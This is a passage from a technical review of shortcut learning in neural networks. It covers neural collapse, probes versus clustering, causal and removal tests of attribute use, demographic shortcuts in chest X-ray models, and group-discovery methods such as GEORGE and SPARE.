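Here ℓ is the loss and λ sets a penalty on large features. This function has exactly one minimum, so every image of the class ends up at the same h. The formula doesn't include the background or the size of the group, so minority images end up at the same point as majority ones.

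The usual measure of collapse is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of those averages around their common centre. The symbol † stands for an inverse that covers only the directions in which the class averages differ, and Tr adds up the diagonal. In words, NC1 compares the variation within classes with the distances between them, and it is zero at full collapse.

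With two classes, the formula reduces to NC1 = 2v/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the class averages and v is the variance within classes along the line that joins them. The formula excludes variation in every other direction, so a bird classifier could have an NC1 near zero even if land and water scenes were far apart in a perpendicular direction. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, also use the ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which includes variation in all directions.

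### How far real networks collapse

The variation within classes often remains substantial. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that it exceeds the variation between classes for a subset of ImageNet, although it is only about 10⁻⁴ as large as the variation between classes for handwritten digits.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) estimated NC1 on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, training for more than three times as long as usual. NC1 fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then stayed roughly constant. Its value on the training data also stayed within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data, where the researchers expected no collapse. So collapse and clusters may hardly conflict on the standard benchmarks.

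However, their measurements on Waterbirds and CelebA cover only the line between the two class averages. They also used 100,352 features per image (2,048 at each of 49 positions). These features apparently come from before the network averages over positions, and the averaged vector that feeds the final layer could be more collapsed.

A spurious correlation may itself limit collapse. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with networks trained on a version in which each class usually came with its own type of image corruption. About 5% of the images broke this correlation. On the ordinary images, NC1 approached zero over 500 epochs. On the corrupted ones, it fell quickly for about 60 epochs, while the network learned the shortcut, and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues attribute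 the plateau to the minority images, which were too few to make the network fully rearrange features it had already arranged by type of corruption.

Theories of collapse on imbalanced data mostly concern classes of unequal size. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) describes how, beyond a certain imbalance, the final layer's weights for the small classes become identical. This result doesn't apply to a minority group within a class, such as landbirds on water, because the group has no final-layer weights of its own.

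### Ten classes recovered from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether structure inside a class survives collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until well after it fitted the training set perfectly, and confirmed that NC1 had fallen close to zero.

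To see what remained, they measured the average squared distance between the representations of every pair of original classes. Early in training, the images formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and the pairs drew together into five clusters only later. Even at the end, two airplanes were clearly closer to each other on average than an airplane was to a dog, and they still were after 1,000 epochs.

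Yang, Steinhardt and Hu then tried to recover the original classes without their labels:

1. Within each merged class, they used t-SNE to reduce the training images' representations to two dimensions.
2. They ran k-means with two clusters on the result, which gave ten groups in all.
3. They fitted a linear classifier to the full representations to predict these groups.
4. They tested it on new images, matching groups to original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

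The accuracy was over 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing from the merged labels alone would give 50%. Although t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, that alone wouldn't make them match the original classes. The method did require knowing in advance that each class had two parts.

In another experiment, they split each of the ten classes randomly in two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Its representations first formed ten clusters, and the two halves of each original class stayed relatively close even after the network had learned to tell them apart. So the content of the images affected the representation both when the labels were too coarse and when they were too fine.

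Sohoni and colleagues linked separation within a class to differences in accuracy, but Yang, Steinhardt and Hu later found that separation can occur without them.

### Why the differences survive

A real network computes each layer from the one before, so it can't move every image to any point it likes. Tirer and colleagues represent this by adding a penalty, (β/2)‖h − h₀‖², that keeps h close to the image's features h₀ in an earlier layer. They also use squared error as the loss, which makes it possible to solve for h. Two images of the same class have the same target, so the target cancels when one solution is subtracted from the other:

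h − h′ = β (WᵀW + (λ + β)I)⁻¹ (h₀ − h₀′).

In directions the final layer doesn't use, WᵀW is zero, and every difference shrinks by the same factor, β/(β + λ). If the land and water scenes were five standard deviations apart in one of these directions before the layer, they are still five apart after it. Differences shrink faster in the directions the final layer uses. K-means depends only on relative distances, so it finds the same clusters in a class that has shrunk evenly to a thousandth of its size. A linear probe can make up for the shrinking with larger weights.

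This explains how a separation can survive, but not how it forms. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu prove a theorem about that for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four normally distributed clouds whose centres are perpendicular to one another. Clouds 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clouds 3 and 4 have the label −1. Training changes only the hidden weights. If x₁ and x₂ come from cloud 1 and x₃ comes from cloud 2, then after training, with high probability,

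‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₃)‖.

The proof tracks how strongly each neuron responds to each centre. For a cloud labelled +1, a response r grows by roughly ητ²r²/8 per step, where η is the learning rate and τ is the centre's distance from the origin. Because growth is proportional to r², if a neuron starts out responding more strongly to cloud 1 than to cloud 2, the gap widens. The centres are perpendicular, so its response to cloud 2 changes independently, and other neurons come to respond more strongly to cloud 2.

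The theorem applies while the responses are still small, so it describes how clusters form, not what happens to them during collapse. It is also asymptotic. For the example parameters that Yang, Steinhardt and Hu give, the proof's conditions hold only when the inputs have an astronomically large number of dimensions. In their simulations, though, separate clusters appeared with 512 dimensions and were more distinct when the centres were farther apart.

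### Airplanes are not backgrounds

The subclasses in the CIFAR-10 experiment were not spurious attributes. Airplanes occur in only one merged class, so recognizing an airplane is enough to label it correctly. Airplanes and dogs also have little in common, so the network has few ways to get the label right other than detecting each of them. A water background, by contrast, occurs with both types of bird, and a network can classify the birds without it.

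Even subclasses of this kind don't always separate. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 families of similar objects, and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained a ResNet-18 on it using only the family labels. The network separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. When they trained on random groups of the 100 classes instead, the classes within each group separated much better.

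*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) offers a theory that fits this pattern. In its model, the subclasses of a class share a common feature, and each also has its own, rarer feature. A network trained on class labels learns the common feature well but can barely detect the rarer ones. Randomly paired classes lack a strong common feature, so the network has to learn the feature specific to each.

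The architecture matters too. DenseNet, another convolutional network, behaved like the ResNet, but a VGG network collapsed without separating the original classes at any stage. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu have no explanation for this.

### What the correlation adds

Unlike the CIFAR-10 subclasses, a spurious attribute that the network uses pushes the two groups in a class to different scores. In the earlier calculation with p = 0.95 and a core margin of 4, majority examples had a margin of 5.51 and minority examples had one of 2.49. If the score were the only feature, NC1 would be

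2p(1 − p)γₛ² / (γ_c + (2p − 1)γₛ)²,

where γ_c is the core margin and γₛ the attribute margin. This comes to about 0.008, which looks like near-complete collapse even though the two groups have entirely different scores. As the core margin grows, NC1 goes to zero, but the gap between the groups approaches 2.94 and never closes.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that the groups' scores can separate very early. In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature v_c, an attribute vₛ and noise, with all the features perpendicular. They train a two-layer network with squared error. At first the network is almost linear, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily, in proportion to

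- core feature: ‖v_c‖² n_c/n
- attribute: ‖vₛ‖² (n_c,ₛ − n_c′,ₛ)/n

Here n is the number of training examples, n_c is the number in class c, and n_c,ₛ and n_c′,ₛ are the numbers with attribute s in class c and in the other class. If the classes are equally common, the ratio of the attribute's contribution to the core feature's is (2p − 1)‖vₛ‖²/‖v_c‖². The factor 2p − 1 also determines the attribute's early advantage in the other analyses of small networks.

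The attribute pushes a majority example towards its correct label and a minority example towards the wrong one. Suppose that every majority group has at least K examples, every minority group has at most k, and all attributes are equally strong. The average outputs of the two groups in a class then differ by at least

2‖vₛ‖²(K − k)/n,

multiplied by a factor that grows with training time. If this difference is large compared with the noise, the outputs separate nearly all the training examples by group, with high probability.

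Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also analyse a slightly later stage, when the almost linear network has finished learning. They prove that if the attribute has much less noise relative to its strength than the core feature does, the network's output for majority examples depends almost entirely on the attribute. The theorem requires the minority groups' share of the data to shrink as the dataset grows, so it doesn't cover a share fixed at 5%.

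They illustrated both results with a small convolutional network trained on coloured digits. Up to the second epoch, its outputs followed colour almost exclusively. Within a class, the outputs separated majority digits from minority digits, and minority digits of different colours from one another.

### A readable attribute that k-means misses

K-means can miss an attribute that is easy to detect with a probe. Suppose that, within a class, the background shifts one feature by +1 or −1, and an unrelated attribute, such as whether the bird is flying, shifts another feature by +3 or −3. All four combinations are equally common, and each feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

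A probe that checks whether the first feature is positive makes about three errors in ten million. K-means, by contrast, favours the division with the lowest average squared distance:

| Clusters | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| One | 10.08 |
| Two, divided by background | 9.08 |
| Two, divided by flight | 1.08 |
| Four, divided by both | 0.08 |

With two clusters, k-means divides the images by whether the bird is flying. Half the images in each cluster then have a water background, so an image's cluster gives no information about its background. Using four clusters solves the problem here. With ten unrelated binary properties like flight, plus the background, separating every combination could take 2,048 clusters.

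The general conditions for a probe and for k-means are quite different. Let δ be the difference between the average features of the two groups, and suppose the features vary normally around each average with the same covariance Σ. The best linear probe then has a balanced accuracy of

Φ(½ √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe can give noisy directions little weight, so it needs only some direction in which the groups are far apart relative to the noise. K-means gives every direction equal weight. If the groups are well separated and the noisiest direction is perpendicular to δ, the earlier comparison for round clouds still roughly applies, with that direction's standard deviation s in place of σ. Two-cluster k-means then divides by background when

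p(1 − p)‖δ‖² > 2s²/π,

where p is now the larger group's share of the class. So the attribute has to account for enough of the variance within the class.

In the example, the backgrounds are 2 units apart. For k-means to divide by background instead of flight, they would have to be more than 6 units apart with equal groups, and almost 14 with a 95:5 split. *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the separation k-means needs, relative to cluster width, grows with the square root of the ratio of cluster sizes. For the 19:1 ratio within each Waterbirds class, the square root is about 4.4. For k-medoids, a related method that uses ordinary distances instead of squared ones, the separation needed grows with the ratio itself.

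Group sizes also help explain the gender clusters in CelebA. Dark-haired people are almost evenly divided between men and women, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25. Men make up only 6% of the blond images, so p(1 − p) is about 0.054 there. If the distance between men and women were the same in both classes, dividing by gender would lower the average squared distance more than four times as much among dark-haired people as among blond people.

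A stronger correlation therefore helps clustering by moving the groups' scores farther apart, but hinders it by making the minority groups smaller. The table shows the combined effect for a network that has so far learned only the attribute, when the gap between the two groups' scores is 2 log(p/(1 − p)). The last column shows how much splitting a class's scores by group reduces the average squared distance.

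| Agreement rate p | Gap in scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 2.77 | 1.23 |
| 0.92 | 4.88 | 1.76 |
| 0.95 | 5.89 | 1.65 |
| 0.99 | 9.19 | 0.84 |
| 0.999 | 13.81 | 0.19 |

If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, splitting the majority group in half reduces the within-cluster variance by about 0.64. K-means would then find the groups at agreement rates from 0.8 to 0.99, but not at 0.6, where they overlap, or at 0.999, where the minority is too small. At an agreement rate of 0.95, learning the core feature eventually halves the gap between the groups, which cuts the reduction from separating them to a quarter, or 0.41. This is less than the 0.64 from splitting the majority, so k-means on the scores would find the groups early in training and miss them later, even if the noise stayed the same.

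## Does a readable attribute show that the classifier uses it?

A classifier can only use an attribute that its representation encodes, but as Sevetlidis's construction showed, it can also encode one that it ignores. Suppose a network turns each photograph into just two numbers, h(x) = (b, a), where b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The final layer has weights (1, 0), so its score is

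s = 1·b + 0·a = b.

A probe with weights (0, 1) predicts the background with 100% accuracy, even if each bird type appears equally often on land and water. K-means would also split each class perfectly by background, because nothing else varies within a class. Yet moving a bird from water to land never changes the classifier's prediction.

The same representation could feed quite different final layers:

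| Final-layer weights | Score, waterbird on water | Score, waterbird on land | Probe accuracy for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 100% |
| (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 100% |

With weights (1, 0.9) the classifier gets minority images right by only a small margin, and with (1, 2) it gets all of them wrong. Probe accuracy depends only on the representation, so it can't distinguish these classifiers.

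An unused attribute can also be mixed into features that the classifier uses. If the two features were b + a and b − a, where a is the background, both would respond to the background, but a final layer that adds them would get 2b, which doesn't depend on it. So finding neurons that respond to water doesn't prove that the classifier uses the background.

### Checking the final layer's weights

One way to test whether the classifier uses the background is to examine its final layer. Let w be the difference between the two classes' weights, and let δ be the difference between the average representations of landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Then w · δ equals the difference between the two groups' average scores. If w and δ are perpendicular, the averages are equal.

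The size of w · δ relative to the classifier's usual margins matters more than the angle between w and δ. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, and a small cosine can still produce a large shift if δ is long.

Comparing w with a probe's weights can be misleading, because a good probe also uses features that only help it cancel noise. Suppose the noise in each of two features has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.8, and the background shifts only the first feature, by 1. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). A final layer with weights w = (0.8, 1) is perpendicular to the probe's weights, but the background still shifts its average score by 0.8, about half of the score's standard deviation.

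But w · δ can be zero even when the classifier uses the background, because the background might raise some birds' scores and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. It can also be nonzero when the classifier ignores the background, if the two groups differ in something else, such as the species they contain.

### What group-robust training changes

Group-robust methods use group labels during training to improve accuracy on minority groups. In the 2024 workshop paper *Towards Understanding Why Group Robustness Methods Work*, Raymond, Alvarado and colleagues found that both standard and group-robust models retain spurious information, even when it is irrelevant to the task. They attribute the robust models' success to a cleaner separation of spurious and core features in the representation, and to training that encourages the final layer to become orthogonal to the spurious features.

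The second difference may matter more. Izmailov and colleagues compared standard training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO can do much better on the worst group, but the two methods performed similarly after the researchers refitted the last layer of both networks. They conclude that group DRO's advantage comes mostly from better last-layer weights rather than better core features. The *BiasFlow* results fit this account, since gender stayed about as readable whether or not the training method was meant to reduce reliance on it.

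### Changing only the attribute

The most direct test is to change the attribute in the input and see whether the prediction changes. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, define a classifier's dependence on an attribute in this way, by comparing

c(h(x)) and c(h(x′)),

where x′ is the input as it would have been with a different value of the attribute. Waterbirds suits this test well, because anyone with the bird outlines can paste the same bird onto another scene. The test covers the whole network, and it works no matter where or in what form the network encodes the background.

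Changing a spurious attribute shouldn't change the prediction. Other attributes do affect the label, as age affects the risk of many diseases. For these, Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the attribute should affect the prediction as much as it affects the label. They estimate the effect on the label and train classifiers to match it.

The edit has to change the attribute and nothing else, which is hard to guarantee. A pasted bird may have visible edges or the wrong lighting, and the classifier might respond to those. A negative result also applies only to the edits tested. A classifier that ignores a switch from forest to lake might still respond to open ocean.

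### Race in medical images

Sometimes nobody knows how to make the edit. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On images from other datasets, the networks' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

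The researchers could not identify what the networks were detecting. Models that predicted race from age, sex, disease and body build instead of images reached at most 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of a chest X-ray as with all of it, and they did better than chance even with X-rays shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Without a known feature to change, one can't produce a version of an X-ray that differs only in the patient's race.

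The result doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound videos. Their limited success with race seemed to come from predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Networks trained on race labels show only that the images contain information about race. The dispute is about whether networks trained to detect disease use it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) probed a chest X-ray model trained without such labels and reports that it encoded sex, age and race beyond the level experienced radiologists could detect. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports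 that researchers in the race study also froze a disease model, trained a new final layer to predict race, and took that layer's success as a sign that disease models were likely to use race in their decisions.

Glocker and colleagues object that this inference would also condemn a network like the one with weights (1, 0). They compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every case but gives an unknown number of false alarms. To show how little a positive result means, they fitted race probes to four networks, using 127,118 chest X-rays from a dataset called CheXpert:

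| Network that supplied the features | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as readable from a network trained only on everyday photographs as from a disease detector, so training on disease labels wasn't what made it readable. But this comparison doesn't show whether a disease classifier uses race, because the classifier could still put weight on information that was there before that training.

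Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict race, sex and disease together. It predicted race with an AUROC about 0.17 higher than that of the probes on the disease network, but detected disease about as well as that network did. Its features varied with race and sex mostly along different directions from disease, as would be expected if the final layer could ignore race and sex when predicting disease. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but add that their methods, which relied partly on inspecting plots, could miss weak effects.

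### What accuracy gaps add

An accuracy gap between two groups can have causes other than the attribute. Glocker and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it wrongly labeled 20% of all patients with some finding as "no finding". For Black patients in CheXpert, the rate was 3 percentage points higher. The difference disappeared when they resampled the test set so that racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same share of disease. Black patients in the original data were on average five to eight years younger than the others, so a model that responded to age could have produced much of the gap. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), resampling did not remove the differences between groups.

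Accuracy gaps may still be informative across many models. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the chest X-ray dataset MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. They measured how well a probe could read an attribute from each network, and how much more often the network missed disease in one group than in another.

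Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to identify healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race when it was to detect effusion, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung. Judging by the reported p-values, each correlation is based on roughly 25 to 35 networks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can encode an attribute without using it, but interpret the correlations as evidence of demographic shortcuts.

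That interpretation is plausible, but the training settings could affect each quantity separately. For example, a setting that makes a network learn more detailed features might make age easier to read and also help the network fit the most common kind of patient.

Networks that were fair at the original hospital were not reliably fair elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were fairer at the original hospital were less fair at other sites. Choosing networks that encoded less demographic information, however, often improved fairness at new sites.

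### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

To rule out such common causes, one can deliberately change how strongly the network encodes the attribute. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict both disease and age from the same features. They multiplied the gradient from the age output by a chosen factor before it reached those shared features. A positive factor made the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one weakened that encoding.

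They used 25 factors with five training runs each. For every network, they measured how accurately a new final layer could predict age and how much the disease classifier's error rates varied with age. A positive correlation in the table means that networks that encode age more strongly also have more uneven error rates, which points to a shortcut.

| Task and training data | Attribute | Correlation |
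|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 |
| Effusion, ages made to differ more by diagnosis | Age | 0.67 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 |
| Acne, in skin photographs | Age | 0.18 (not significant) |

In the original data, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without. The correlation became much stronger when Brown and colleagues dropped patients to increase this difference to 11 years, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages.

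Their clearest evidence against relying on probes is that networks that encoded age about equally well used it very differently. Among networks from which the new layer could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates varied by about 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the biased data.

The race result also suggests that a network can encode less of an attribute without becoming worse at its task. Some networks that detected enlarged hearts and encoded race weakly were fairer than the original and just as accurate. But making networks that detected effusion encode age less strongly also made them somewhat less accurate.

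The acne result is less clear than Brown and colleagues suggest. Acne patients in their data were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and the classifier's error rates varied strongly with age. They conclude that a shortcut doesn't seem to explain this variation, because the correlation of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But they count a correlation of 0.22 for effusion as evidence of a shortcut, and the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

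When the method removes information about age from the features, it can also remove signs of disease that resemble signs of ageing, which might alter the error rates by itself. Brown and colleagues also define a shortcut more narrowly than usual, because age can be a legitimate clue to disease. They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without making it much more accurate.

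### Removing the attribute

Another test leaves the trained classifier unchanged and removes the attribute from the representation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated both steps on what remained until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered representation to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured the loss in accuracy.

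Any large change to a representation can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. Before either change, BERT's accuracy was about 94%. (These tests used text with no words hidden.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
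| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read both coarse part of speech and phrase starts fairly well, but of these two, only removing part of speech hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt prediction (0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase starts shows that a readable property can be unimportant at this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase starts in earlier layers.

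The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. BERT's representation has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its last step. This fully restored accuracy for coarse part of speech but raised it to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

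For an image classifier with a linear final layer, removing a single direction u (of length 1) changes the score by exactly

−(w · u)(u · h).

The test then depends on whether w is perpendicular to u, as checking the final layer's weights does. It also depends on having the right u. Suppose the two-number network has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the background, and a probe fitted to correlated data has weights (0.5, 1), so its output depends partly on the bird. Removing the probe's direction changes the network's score from b to 0.8b − 0.4a, which depends on the background even though the original score didn't.

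### Two removal studies on X-rays

Two 2026 studies removed patient characteristics from chest X-ray representations and reached different conclusions about fairness. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied six frozen image models using 230,697 X-rays, 24 patient characteristics and ten diagnostic findings. They removed the part of each model's representation that a linear function of each characteristic could predict, refitted a linear classifier for each finding, and recorded the drop in AUROC.

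| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average drop after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patient data explained about half the variation in these drops. For characteristics with two values, readability explained less than one additional percentage point. This fits the earlier theory, in which the weight on an attribute depends on how well the attribute predicts the label.

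However, Kim and colleagues refitted the classifier after each removal, whereas Elazar and colleagues left BERT's prediction layer unchanged. A small drop in performance after refitting shows that a new classifier can do without the characteristic, but the original one may still have used it. Removing race may also barely change overall performance if the classifier's reliance on it helps with some patients and hurts with others.

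Kim and colleagues also report that removing race barely changed the performance gap between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together did not narrow the gaps between age groups.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed the linearly readable information about sex, race and age from CheXpert representations and trained small neural networks on the result. Without this removal, the classifiers were more likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient was under 40 than if the patient was in the largest age group. Removal reduced this difference from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one image model and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first model, but with only three runs this could be chance. Askari and Golnari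 removed all three attributes at once, so the improvement for younger patients may not be due to removing age information alone.

The choice of measure could explain much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues calculated an AUROC within each group, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the patients in that group. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the "healthy" score of everyone under 40. Their ranking and AUROC stay the same, but more of the sick patients among them now score above the threshold for "healthy". Comparing AUROCs between groups therefore misses the simplest kind of shortcut, in which an attribute shifts a whole group's scores equally. Askari and Golnari compared error rates at a fixed threshold, which can detect such a shift.

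## Can clusters and probes reveal shortcuts nobody has labelled?

Testing whether a classifier uses a shortcut, such as the background, requires someone to suspect that shortcut first. Clustering doesn't require such a guess. GEORGE, a clustering-based method by Sohoni and colleagues, looks for groups within a class on which the classifier may do badly, then trains a new network to do better on them.

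### GEORGE, step by step

1. Train a network on the class labels in the usual way.
2. Reduce its representation of each training image to one or two numbers. One option is UMAP. The other is to keep only the image's position along the direction that the final layer uses, which amounts to its class score.
3. Within each class, try between 2 and 10 clusters and keep the number with the best *silhouette*. For one image this is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster.
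4. If the features came from UMAP, split each cluster into five. Keep a piece as a new cluster if its silhouette beats the one those images had before and it isn't tiny. This step is meant to catch small groups that step 3 missed.
5. Train a second network with group DRO, treating the clusters as the groups. Keep the version with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

The table compares GEORGE with standard training and with group DRO given the true groups. The digit task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 with 95% of the eights removed. The Waterbirds figure for true groups comes from a later comparison by Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues.

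| Worst group on | Standard training | GEORGE | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 89.9% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions without a coloured patch (AUROC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

GEORGE closed about half of the gap on Waterbirds, 60% on the digits and 27% on CelebA. On skin lesions there was no gap to close, because even training with the true groups didn't help. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that lesions without a patch are harder to diagnose.

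Their main reported improvement, 22 percentage points, depends on the validation data. By default, they weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the training set. Without that weighting, minority groups counted for more in choosing the final network, and GEORGE reached 83.3%. Someone who doesn't know the groups can't deliberately collect such a validation set, though they might have one by chance.

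### What the clusters contained

Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that best matched each poorly performing group. Recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster, and precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
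| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using a general-purpose network's features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Digit 8 (found in 80% of runs) | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

A recall of 0.91 means the first cluster contains about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land. A precision of 0.19 means it also contains over 200 waterbirds on water, so someone looking through the cluster would mostly see majority-group images.

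These clusters are also weaker evidence about the representation than they seem. For Waterbirds and CelebA, clustering by class score gave a higher silhouette score than clustering the UMAP features. Sohoni and colleagues concede that clustering by class score is close to picking the images that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE's gain on Waterbirds therefore shows that minority images tend to get low class scores, but it is little evidence that the backgrounds form clusters in the 2,048-dimensional feature space.

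This choice probably hurt GEORGE on CelebA. Le and colleagues found nearly pure clusters of men and women in the full features of a hair-color network, but GEORGE used only a single number. When Sohoni and colleagues instead ran k-means on the features of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, the clusters separated dark-haired men from dark-haired women with about 95% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, almost as high as with the true groups. But the BiT features had a lower silhouette score than the hair-color network's own features, so the automatic procedure would have rejected them. The BiT features also did worse on the other datasets, and on the digits they never isolated the eights.

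GEORGE found groups that nobody had labelled for the experiment. In 70% of runs on skin lesions, it split the benign images without a patch into two clusters. In one of them, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network's AUROC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied lesions, a difference a hospital would want to know about before choosing a threshold. In 60% of runs on digits, GEORGE split the sevens by style, and accuracy was below 90% on sevens with a stroke through the stem. Neither group is itself a shortcut. A low-accuracy cluster may contain examples that break a correlation, or examples that are rare or difficult.

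The worst cluster's accuracy is also a useful warning sign. For the standard network on Waterbirds, it was 76.8%, much closer to the true worst-group accuracy of 63.3% than the overall accuracy of 97.3%. It was still 13.5 points too high because the cluster contained so many majority-group images.

### Other ways to guess the groups

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, uses a network's errors instead of clusters. It trains a network for a limited time, collects the training images that the network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those images many times. This works if the errors come mostly from minority groups, which depends on when the first network's training stops. If it trains too long, it fits every image and leaves no errors to collect. Even before that, most errors can come from the much larger majority group.

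Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues instead use the early stage of training, when their theory predicts that the attribute dominates the network's output. Their algorithm, SPARE, clusters each class's images by the network's output after the first epoch or two, then samples images from small clusters more often. To measure how much the clusters helped, they trained with group DRO on SPARE's clusters. On Waterbirds this gave 87.6%, compared with 76.2% for GEORGE and 91.6% for the full SPARE method. So about three quarters of SPARE's advantage over GEORGE came from better clusters, and the rest came from its sampling.

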